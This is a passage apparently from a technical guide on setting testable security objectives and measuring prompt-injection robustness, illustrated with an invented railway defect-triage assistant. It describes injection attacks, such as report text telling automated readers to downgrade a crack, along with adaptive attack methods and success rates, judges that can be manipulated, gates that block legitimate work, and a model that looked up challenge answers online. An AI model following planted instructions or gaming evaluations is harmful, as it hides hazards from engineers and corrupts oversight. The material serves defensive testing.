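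Microsoft treats some prompt injections as vulnerabilities. It fixed EchoLeak, a multi-stage attack that received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in 2025. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance reported an injection that made an agent built with Copilot Studio leak data. Microsoft rated it critical, classed it as information disclosure, and issued a fix within two months. It also addressed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws which, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, exposed emails, stored files and calendar entries. The Copilot Studio leak and CoSnitch both gave outsiders private data, but Microsoft's published severity classification covers more than information disclosure. Its "Inference Manipulation" category is for vulnerabilities that let someone manipulate a model's response to individual requests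 without modifying the model.

Vendors have some good reasons for caution. A conventional bug is a departure from what the software should do, but tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that an AI feature may have no specification beyond responding helpfully. An unhelpful response may be something the model has always done, may not recur on a second attempt, and may be impossible for the vendor to fix. Reports are also increasing quickly. The same post cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, which runs reward programmes, showing that validated reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210% and prompt-injection findings by 540%.

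An attack with no complete fix can still do harm. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, but calls it a class of vulnerability and wants risk owners to know that some of the risk will remain. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a similar warning from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a group that publishes widely used lists of software risks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often "sit outside traditional threat models", which makes them harder to classify and report. If so, a report that fails a vendor's traditional criteria may still describe a real problem. Some programmes already accept these reports. 0DIN, which pays for flaws in AI models, lists prompt injection with a severity from low to high.

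The two sides disagree partly because they are judging different things. A vendor with thousands of customers cannot know what each one uses the product for, but it can check whether an attack crossed an access boundary. The railway knows that a critical crack must not drop down the list. If a researcher showed that a contractor's sentence could lower the crack's rank, the vendor could reasonably find no vulnerability in its product, but the railway would still have a violation in its system.

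The operator should also read the vulnerability reports that a vendor rejects. Revealing a system prompt may do no harm by itself, but the operator's threat model may assume that contractors cannot see the assistant's instructions. If a contractor can extract them, that assumption is false, and the contractor can word their own next report to fit the instructions.

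## Writing an objective that can be tested

The rail operator has decided that no critical defect may be downgraded below same-day repair, or left out of the shift report, without an engineer's sign-off. Two testers could still disagree about whether the assistant had met this objective. They might disagree about whether a single missed crack in 10,000 is a failure, or whether a sign-off counts if the engineer approved 50 changes with one click. The operator has to settle these questions in the wording of the objective before anyone runs a test.

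### Four forms

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that an objective may be binary, threshold-based, probabilistic or context-dependent.

A binary objective, or hard constraint, suits actions that ordinary software can recognise and block, such as removing a defect from the list before an engineer has confirmed the repair. It suits a model's judgement less well, because even a thousand good runs do not prove that the assistant never misreads a report.

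A threshold sets a level for something measurable. The railway might require every critical defect to reach an engineer within 30 minutes of the upload. Thresholds work well for delays, counts and scores on a fixed set of cases.

An objective can set a maximum probability of failure, which also covers cases the tester never tries. Objectives for labels, rankings and summaries usually need this form, because a learned model may handle one report correctly and fail on another that differs by a few words.

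A context-dependent rule changes with the situation. For example, the railway might treat shorter cracks as critical on freezing nights, when rails break more easily. The operator should take the context from a source that the attacker cannot write to. If the assistant learned which lines were closed from contractors' reports, a contractor could switch off a rule by claiming that a line was closed.

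### The parts of a complete statement

For behaviour that varies, the core of the objective is a limit on a probability:

P(violation | attack class *A*, *n* attempts) ≤ *c*

*A* is the kind of attack, *n* is the maximum number of attempts against one case, and *c* is the ceiling. The formula means that the probability of at least one violation in up to *n* attempts of kind *A* is no more than *c*.

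An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A contractor with a 1% chance per report has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five reports. To keep the total at 1%, the railway would need to hold each attempt to about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Real attempts are seldom independent. An adaptive attacker, who sees part of the result and changes the wording, may do better each time, while one who resubmits the same failed sentence gains little. So the ceiling should apply to the whole series of attempts.

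With invented numbers, the full rail objective is:

> When contractors manipulate report text, the assistant mishandles at most 1 in 100 critical defects, where mishandling means ranking a defect below same-day repair or leaving it out of the shift report without an engineer's sign-off. In ordinary use, it sends at most 10% of non-critical defects for same-day repair.

Some of the parts need definitions, which the operator keeps with the statement:

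| Part | In the rail objective |
|---|---|
| Protected outcome | Engineers see every critical defect in time to repair it that day |
| Cases covered | Defects on open lines that the railway's engineering standard classes as critical |
| Attacker allowed for | A contractor who can submit up to five reports about a defect, but cannot alter the images, the model or the list |
| Observable failure | When the shift report goes out, the defect is below same-day repair or missing from the report |
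| Ceiling and confidence | 1 in 100, which the test must support with 95% confidence |
| Permitted exceptions | A named engineer opened the photograph and approved the change to that defect |
| Matching limit | At most 10% of non-critical defects go to same-day repair in ordinary use |

The confidence level determines how many cases the tester must run. The ceiling of 1 in 100 is weaker than the earlier "no critical defect", and the manager who is responsible for track safety has to accept it openly. The ceiling applies to critical defects that a contractor is trying to hide, which should be a small share of all critical defects. The railway can keep the same protected outcome and set a separate ceiling for another attack class, such as contractors who paint patterns beside cracks.

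### Making vague statements testable

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 security or safety benchmarks for agents that use tools, and found that only seven (9%) had requirements that someone could check against the agent's actions. It found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals with the main term undefined, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

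Allahbakhsh and colleagues give three examples of statements that are too general to test. Each can be made testable by attaching it to a system and filling in the parts. The numbers here are again invented:

| Vague statement | Testable version |
|---|---|
| The assistant should be trustworthy (incident triage) | When an outsider plants text in web pages or logs, the assistant downgrades or closes at most 1 in 200 high-severity incidents without an analyst's confirmation. In ordinary use, it escalates at most 15% of low-severity alerts. |
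| The model should be reliable (face-recognition door) | When a stranger holds up a printed photograph of an employee, the door opens for at most 1 in 100 strangers within three tries. It turns away at most 2% of employees. |
| The system should be safe (clinical advice) | When someone has altered one document that the system retrieves, at most 1 in 1,000 answers recommend a dose above the hospital's listed maximum. In ordinary use, the system declines to answer at most 5% of questions. |

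The clinical version covers only excessive doses. A hospital would need separate statements for other dangerous advice, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. Making an objective testable often narrows it, so the people who wrote the vague statement should check what the new one leaves out.

### Why the objective needs a matching limit

Each testable version ends with a limit on how much ordinary use may suffer. Without that limit, a triage assistant could pass by escalating every alert, a door by refusing everyone, and a clinical system by never giving advice. The rail assistant could send all 2,000 defects a month for same-day repair, and the crews would not know which to repair first.

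Real defences can drift towards blocking everything. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied gates that block an agent's action if a model acting as judge finds it suspicious. Ray set the blocking threshold for 23 judges so that each would miss at most 5% of violations. All 23 blocked everything, because Ray had only 35 violations to calibrate on, too few to guarantee that limit at any milder threshold. In a separate experiment with a working agent, the stricter of two gates reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

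A score that counts only blocked runs can make over-blocking look like success. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had language models translate an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into machine-checkable rules, then applied those rules to recorded runs of the agent. On ordinary tasks, not designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as strong coverage. Many of the blocks may have been correct, because the policy requires confirmation before a write and the agents often had not obtained it. But a single rule that refused every write would have scored 259 out of 259, and the study did not measure how useful the agent remained. Mondl and colleagues do warn, based on their own field testing, that developers switch off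 protections that interfere too much.

Ray recommends stating the two rates as a pair, for example at most 5% of violations missed and at most 10% of legitimate actions blocked. Any judge working from fixed information has a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each miss rate, and adjusting the threshold cannot improve on it. If the rail assistant cannot meet both limits, the operator needs better information, such as crack lengths taken directly from the inspection equipment.

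The matching limit should depend on how much extra work the organisation can handle. Suppose 40 of the railway's 2,000 monthly defects are critical. A 10% limit on the other 1,960 would allow 196 unnecessary same-day jobs a month, or six or seven a day, which is almost five for every real one. If the crews can handle only three extra jobs a day, the limit should be about 5%.

### Failure criteria and severity

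A failure criterion turns the objective into something a tester can observe in a single case. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to fix these criteria before the test and to separate them by severity. In their scheme, a low-severity deviation is wrong but harmless, a medium-severity one misleads someone but people can still reverse it, and a high-severity one leads to consequences such as unauthorised action or a delayed response. Severity also depends on how much authority the system has and whether other controls would catch the error.

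For the rail assistant, the criteria might be:

| Severity | What the tester observes for a critical defect, with no valid sign-off | Counts towards the 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| High | It is below same-day repair and missing from the shift report, or gone from the list altogether | Yes |
| Medium | It is below same-day repair but still in the shift report, or missing from the report but still in the same-day band | Yes |
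| Low | It is in the right band and in the report, but the contractor's text has changed how the assistant describes it | No |

The medium cases are violations, although an engineer who reads both the report and the list could still find the crack. The low cases show only behavioural susceptibility, but the tester should record them because a contractor who can change the description may be close to changing the rank.

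Even careful criteria can be ambiguous. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count it as a failure if their security assistant's summary omits "relevant indicators of compromise", but two analysts might disagree about which indicators are relevant. The tester can avoid this by listing the facts that the summary of each test incident must contain. In the rail test, engineers would decide which sample defects are critical before they see any of the assistant's rankings, and the tester would store a dated copy of their labels with the criteria.

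### How statements go wrong

**An attacker can make the outcome fail while the system still satisfies a proxy for it.** Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that an inspection system's objective might be to escalate safety-critical defects that exceed a defined confidence or severity threshold. If confidence is the model's own score, an attacker can hide a crack by lowering that score below the threshold. The system then meets its objective without escalating the defect. The railway avoids this by defining "critical" with its engineering standard, which does not depend on the assistant's output.

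A low violation count can be a proxy too. Hong and colleagues wrote the 88-rule medical policy that Mondl and colleagues later translated, and built software checks for 23 of its rules. They report no violations with the checks in place, which they say is true by construction because the checks block anything the study would count as a violation. When Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 of those runs against rules covering more of the policy, the rules blocked 167 of them. Some of those blocks may have been unnecessary, but the original count of zero violations covered only about a quarter of the policy.

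**The ceiling comes from accuracy on clean data.** Suppose the vendor reports that the rail assistant misses 0.5% of critical defects when contractors write honest reports, and the operator adopts 0.5% as its ceiling under attack. That figure measures performance without interference and is unrelated to how much harm the railway will accept. Ray shows that if a gate keeps the total risk below δ on ordinary data, and an attacker can raise the miss rate by up to η at each of *n* steps, the guarantee weakens to δ + *n*η. With δ at 0.5%, η at 2% and five steps, the bound rises to 10.5%. In the relevant experiment, Ray found that most of the judges missed more after a small change to the text they read.

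**Key words have no definition.** "The assistant gives appropriate advice" leaves the tester to decide what is appropriate, probably after seeing the advice. Hong and colleagues found a sales-software benchmark whose designers had apparently not settled what counted as private. One task expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified, but another expects it to answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues could not write one rule that fitted both tasks without changing the benchmark's labels.

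**Someone changes the criteria after seeing the results.** Suppose the assistant misses 3 critical defects in 100, and a manager notices that two of them appeared in an update 20 minutes after the shift report. The manager may be right that the update should count as part of the report, if engineers read it. In that case the tester should publish the result under the original criteria, explain the change and run fresh cases under the new ones.

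### Which parts software can enforce

Part of the rail objective does not need to depend on the model. The separate machine that kept the intruder from moving the crack could also block the assistant from lowering any defect's rank without an engineer's sign-off. The machine does not read the contractor's report, so nothing written there can change what it blocks. If the machine works and the assistant has no other way to edit the list, "no defect's rank is lowered without sign-off" is a hard rule.

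However, the rule protects a defect only if its starting rank is correct. If the contractor's first report arrives with the photograph, the assistant may rank the crack as minor at the start. The gate would then have nothing to block, because no rank has changed. The operator could start every defect in the same-day band, but then engineers would have to sign off nearly 2,000 reductions a month or the list would exceed the 10% limit. A fixed rule that sets the starting rank from measured crack length would solve much of this problem. The assistant would still have to judge defects that the equipment does not measure, and would still have some probability of ranking them wrongly.

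The rule against omitting defects from the shift report is also only partly enforceable. Software can insert a list of every same-day defect and prevent the assistant from editing it. Hong and colleagues call this a response template. The assistant could still write a summary above the list that makes a dangerous crack sound trivial, and no simple check would catch every way of doing that.

Hong and colleagues examined which requirements hard rules could enforce for an airline's customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a customer owns the ticket they want to cancel. The rest concerned tone, invented information, following a procedure, or common sense. When the agents had the enforceable rules only in their instructions,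 they broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The checks prevented those violations without reducing task completion, perhaps because an agent that received an error message could try a permitted action instead. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5, both now old. Language models had drafted the medical policy, so the 74% may not hold for rules a hospital would write.

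A team can sometimes make a requirement enforceable by rewording it. Under one airline rule, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Software can check this condition perfectly, but the condition would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

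### Policy languages for agents

Since 2025, researchers and companies have produced languages for writing such rules so that a machine can check them. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced one for limiting what language-model agents do while they run. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud division had brought the approach to a major commercial service. Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control, or describe them in ordinary English, which is converted automatically. A gateway outside the agent's code then checks every request to use a tool against these rules.

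Cedar by itself keeps no history, which Mondl and colleagues identify as a limitation for agents because whether an action is acceptable often depends on what came before. Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on past events (InfoQ, 2026). A rule can require that something happened earlier, or limit how often it happens within a period. The railway could use it to stop the assistant from lowering more than five ranks for one contractor in a day. But AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that each condition covers only events from the same session. If a contractor's reports fell into several sessions, the limit would restart in each one unless the operator grouped the reports under one session.

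Other work extends what a rule can refer to. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) covers chains of events that pass through several agents. With such a rule, the railway could forbid any rank reduction that traces back to a contractor's text, even if a second agent had summarised it first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that languages that can only allow or deny a request are still too limited. An operator may also want to remove one of an agent's abilities for the rest of a session, for instance by stopping it from lowering ranks once it has read a contractor's report.

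Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address assistants whose permitted actions depend on the user's request. A separate model, which is given the request but none of the material an attacker might have written, drafts a policy for that task. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount listed there. To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on a benchmark of short tasks and 62–85% on one with longer tasks. Agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks with the policies as without them.

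Many of the remaining attacks are hard to exclude because they use tools that the task needs. In the longer benchmark, one attack goal is to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation while the agent compiles interview feedback. The agent must write that file, so a rule that permits the write does not ensure that the contents are true. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that exact rules generally cannot define whether a text faithfully summarises a document. Their system can use a language model to judge this, but the security test assumes that the attacker has fooled the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) similarly describes policies that can combine exact conditions with the results of checks for harmful content and exposed sensitive information. A reader of such a policy needs to know which conditions are exact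 and which depend on a classifier that can be wrong.

These languages also have difficulty with required actions that don't happen. A gate can refuse an action, but an assistant that leaves a crack out of the shift report has taken no action to refuse. Ray proves more generally that a gate that must decide before each irreversible action, without disturbing acceptable behaviour, can enforce only rules whose violation it can detect at a definite moment. A gate could therefore enforce "The shift report does not go out until it lists every defect in the same-day band", which is violated when an incomplete report goes out, but not "Every critical defect eventually reaches an engineer", which has no definite moment of violation.

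Finally, a system can apply a rule correctly even when the rule itself is wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) includes a proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, that its software evaluates each policy exactly as the policy language defines it. Such a proof rules out faults in the evaluator, but the railway would still be unprotected if someone had defined "critical" as a crack over 50 millimetres when dangerous cracks start at 20. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems usually rely on a language model to translate ordinary language into formal rules, and that nobody has validated its output. Automatic checks can find some mistakes, such as rules that contradict each other, but Ray also proves that in a sufficiently expressive language no program can always determine whether a policy would ever block anything. An engineer should therefore read the translated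 rules and test them on a few defects whose correct ranking is already known.

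## Designing the test and counting violations

A test of the rail objective has to establish whether the assistant mishandles critical defects and whether a contractor's text is the cause. The tester can establish both by comparing how the assistant handles the same defects with and without the attack, but first has to choose the defects and attacks.

### Choosing what to test

The tester starts by listing the behaviours that serve the objective. In the invented railway, the assistant labels the image, summarises the contractor's report, merges apparent duplicates, ranks the defect and drafts the shift report. A mistake in any of these steps could hide a crack from the engineers, so the tester should log every step, not just the final rank.

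Next, the tester lists the influence surfaces and compares each one with the access that the threat model gives the attacker:

| Influence surface | Can the contractor reach it? | Part of this test? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the written report | Yes, in up to five reports per defect | Yes |
| Old reports that the assistant searches | Yes, by having submitted them earlier | Yes |
| Photographs | Not in this attack class | No, painted patterns need their own test |
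| The assistant's prompt and model weights | No | No |
| The repair list | Only through the assistant | No direct changes |

The old reports are easy to overlook. A contractor could plant a sentence in one in January, and the assistant could retrieve it in June while reading someone else's report.

The test cases should resemble the defects the railway will encounter. At 40 critical defects a month, 120 cases are three months' worth, and using every critical defect from those months is safer than letting engineers pick memorable ones. Three winter months would contain too many cold-weather cracks, so the tester might use one month from each of three seasons. Ten photographs of the same crack count as one case. The tester also needs to run a sample of non-critical defects without an attack to check the limit on unnecessary same-day repairs.

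Averages can hide large differences between cases. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attempts to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much more often for some tasks than others. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked, and could enable other cyberattacks. Getting it to steal a large amount of the user's data worked less often, but would do far more harm than getting it to send a harmless email. The rail tester should likewise report results for each type of defect, because a low overall rate could hide a high rate for cracked welds.

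### What testers may manipulate

A conventional test authorisation lists servers, accounts and networks. It might allow a tester to attack the login page but not to log in properly and submit a false report. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to specify whether testers may inject prompts, change retrieved documents, manipulate sensor inputs, create fake tickets, poison test data and trigger tool calls.

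For the railway, testers need a contractor's account, permission to submit false reports and plant old ones, and access to the assistant's logs. They should work on a copy of the system that cannot change the real repair list, since a successful attack on the live system could hide a real crack. If part of the test must use the live system, the defects should be fictitious and an engineer on duty should know about them. The testers must remove their planted reports afterwards, or the assistant may retrieve one months later.

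### Running every case twice

In the baseline run, the assistant receives the photograph and an honest report. The attack run should add the contractor's text to the report and change nothing else. A tester can also add a harmless sentence as long as the contractor's text to the baseline report, in case the report's length alone affects the ranking.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a large scale, with 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain a prompt injection. If the attacked and clean pages had come from different sources, a detector could have scored well by recognising their topics or layouts. A rail test has the same weakness if the attacked reports happen to have blurrier photographs.

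The tester must also reset the system between runs. The rail assistant merges duplicates, so if it still has the baseline report, it may drop the attacked report as a repeat. The crack would disappear from the list, and the tester would wrongly blame the contractor's sentence. Chen and colleagues restored their test environment to the same saved state before every attempt.

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend repeated trials. For each one, they record

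- the versions of the model and its standing prompt;
- the input and any material the system retrieved;
- the tool permissions and the settings that control randomness; and
- the output, the tool calls and the final state of the record.

Without these details, nobody can tell whether a result still applies after an update. DoD warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from any one test.

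Repeated runs do not replace new cases. Running 120 defects five times gives 600 results, but the five results for each defect tend to agree, so the 600 results carry less information than results from 600 different defects would. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models for benchmark results, which can estimate how difficult each item is and how much of the variation comes from different sources. A simpler approach is to calculate one rate per defect and analyse the 120 rates.

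### The rail result

Suppose the tester runs each of the 120 critical defects once with an honest report and once with a report that tells automated readers to file the defect as minor. These are the invented results:

| | Violation with the attack | No violation with the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation without the attack** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **No violation without the attack** | 20 | 98 | 118 |
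| **Total** | 21 | 99 | 120 |

The violation rate is 2/120, or 1.7%, without the attack and 21/120, or 17.5%, with it. Another 120 defects would probably give somewhat different rates, so each needs an interval. The simplest textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −0.6% to 4.0% for the baseline, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small counts:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

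Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the baseline, the interval is (0.0327 ± 0.0279)/1.032, or 0.5% to 5.9%. For the attack, it is (0.1910 ± 0.0698)/1.032, or 11.7% to 25.3%. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh defects, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

An exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two runs. It uses only the 21 defects whose result changed (coincidentally also the number of violations under attack) and leaves out the 99 whose result stayed the same. Of the 21, 20 failed only with the attack and one failed only without it. If the attack had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would then be 2 × (1 + 21)/2²¹, or 44 in 2,097,152. This gives a *p*-value of about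 0.00002, so chance is a very poor explanation. The *p*-value does not measure the size of the effect, which is 19 extra violations in 120 cases, or about 16 percentage points.

The defect that failed only with the honest report suggests that the assistant's results sometimes vary by chance. One or two of the 20 might also have failed by chance. The tester can check by running those 20 several more times in both conditions.

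The attack result clearly exceeds the 1% ceiling, since even the lower end of the interval is 11.7%. The observed baseline rate is also above 1%, but the evidence is weaker, because an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce two or more violations in 120 cases about 34% of the time. If a larger baseline test confirmed a rate above 1%, the assistant would be exceeding the ceiling even without an attacker. Blocking hidden instructions would not fix that quality problem, and the operator might need better photographs or a different model.

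### What zero violations can prove

Suppose the operator repairs the assistant and the next test finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the probability of *n* independent trials without a violation would be 0.99ⁿ. To support a 1% ceiling with 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be 5% or less, which first happens at 299 trials. At the same confidence level, 120 trials without a violation support a ceiling of only about 2.5%. At 40 critical defects a month, the railway would need more than seven months to collect enough defects for 299 trials.

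This test is also hard to pass. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would complete 299 trials without a violation only about 22% of the time. The operator can instead decide in advance to run 473 trials and allow one violation, which supports the same ceiling.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5 model, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this supports a ceiling of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. That is a very good result, but the rail operator could not use a test of that size to claim a ceiling of 1%.

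These calculations cover only the kinds of attack that the tester tried. If all 299 reports contained the same sentence, the result applies only to that sentence. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. By the formula above, 6,000 failures would support a ceiling of 0.05%, but only if future attackers resembled those who had already failed.

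An attack can also fail because the attacking software is not working properly. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injections, tried a program that uses its score to improve its attacks. Against most of the defended models, the score never rose above zero, so the program had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that a failed run of this kind "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A rail tester should first show that the attack method works on a version of the assistant with its defences off.

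Some attacks are almost impossible to find by sampling. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls testing for every possible backdoor trigger intractable. If the rail model had learned to ignore cracks next to a particular symbol, 299 photographs without that symbol would not reveal the backdoor.

### Five reports instead of one

The rail objective allows the contractor up to five reports per defect, but the test used only one. If each report had an independent 17.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be 1 − 0.825⁵, or about 62%.

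Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some cases are easier to attack than others. Suppose the contractor's sentence always works on the same 21 defects and never on the other 99. Sending each report five times would leave the rate at 17.5%. If every defect were equally vulnerable, the rate would rise to 62%. A test that sends one report per defect cannot distinguish these possibilities. The tester should send up to five reports about each defect and count one violation if any of them succeeds.

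Published results can differ widely from what the independence formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites figures from the security company Gray Swan showing that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% with ten, which is fairly close, but 99% with 100. CAISI repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

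The effect of repetition also depends on the setting, so a success rate from one setting is weak evidence about another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of known attacks is easy to run and repeat, but it can make a system look much safer than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with a method suited to it, such as a program that rewrites the attack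 according to its score, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Against one defence, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while a group of human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

The weakness extends beyond 2025 models. *BrowseSafe++* tests seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The attacker starts with an injection, usually one found on a real website. After each failure, one language model works out what went wrong and another rewrites the injection. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. In *IterInject* (2026), which used a similar method on four models, attacks succeeded in 635 of 992 cases, only 19 of them with the first version of the attack. The successful attacks needed about three attempts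 on average, fewer than the rail contractor's five.

The attacker's skill matters as well as the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see the best attacks so far. Each could make 20 attempts, for a total of 320 per scenario. Against the most robust target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attackers using the same model succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. Attackers using weaker Gemini models succeeded in almost none within 150. A tester who had used only those weaker models would have reported an almost perfect defence, so the record should state the attacker's model and number of attempts along with the target's details.

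However, adaptation does not always help. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers gave an attacking model ten turns to jailbreak a target and told it how well its earlier attempts had worked. In the first experiments, this was no more effective than repeating the opening attempt ten times independently. The comparison is useful because a success rate that rises over ten attempts may reflect only the extra chances. A rail tester can likewise compare five adapted reports with five fresh copies of the first one.

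Testers risk tuning an attack to the test cases. CAISI avoided this by developing attacks on one random set of tasks and measuring them on another. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time on the second set, and the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The railway could develop its attacks on 40 old defects and keep the 120 for measurement. If the contractor is allowed to adapt during the five reports, the tester should decide beforehand how it will adapt.

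The source of the starting attacks also matters, because attacks collected against weak models are a poor test of a strong one. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In later tests, attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

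The competition also shows how much the denominator matters. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. Only 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The rail objective is about defects, so its rate should be the share of defects that a contractor hides, however many reports that takes.

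### Errors in judging

Most of the rail criteria do not need a judge. A program can check whether a defect is in the same-day band, whether it appears in the shift report, and whether a named engineer approved the change. Deciding whether a summary makes a dangerous crack sound trivial requires judgement.

Evaluators often give that job to a language model. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that automated grading can handle many results and treat different models consistently. But Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be unreliable because they are open to the same sorts of manipulation as the systems they judge. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the rail test, a judge that reads the contractor's report could follow the instruction hidden in it,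 so the tester should show the judge only the engineers' list of facts and the assistant's summary. The summary may still repeat some of the contractor's text.

Small error rates distort the violation count most when violations are rare. Suppose a model judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases. With 21 real violations in 120 cases, it would flag about 19 of them and two harmless cases, so the total would still be about 21. In the baseline, with two real violations, it would flag about four cases, doubling the measured rate. In a test of 299 cases with no violations, it would flag about six.

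If the tester knows both error rates, the correction is

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the share of real violations the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags. For the baseline, (3.47% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) gives back 1.7%. To estimate *s* and *f*, engineers have to judge a sample of the cases themselves, including some that the model passed. The tester should estimate them separately for the attack runs, since the attack may also affect the judge.

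An engineer who knows which reports contained the attack may look harder for violations in those. The tester can hide that information, have two engineers judge each doubtful case independently, and record how often they disagree. A third engineer can settle disagreements, but if there are many, the criterion probably needs rewriting.

A scoring rule can also measure the wrong thing. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, examined 140 attacks that still worked on the defended model. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task, so a tester who checked only task completion would have missed more than half of the violations. A rule that counts partial progress makes the reverse mistake and reports too many violations. *Divide and Inject* (2026) uses graded scores to guide the attacker's search, but counts a success only if the agent's actions and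 the final state of the system show that the attack achieved its goal.

Reading the logs can reveal other scoring errors. When CAISI reviewed records from a set of hacking challenges, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three of them by looking up the answers online. The scorer had accepted the answers because they were correct. In the rail test, a crack might be missing from the shift report because the server timed out. The objective would still have failed, but the tester should check the log before attributing the failure to the contractor.

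### Too much access, or too little of the system

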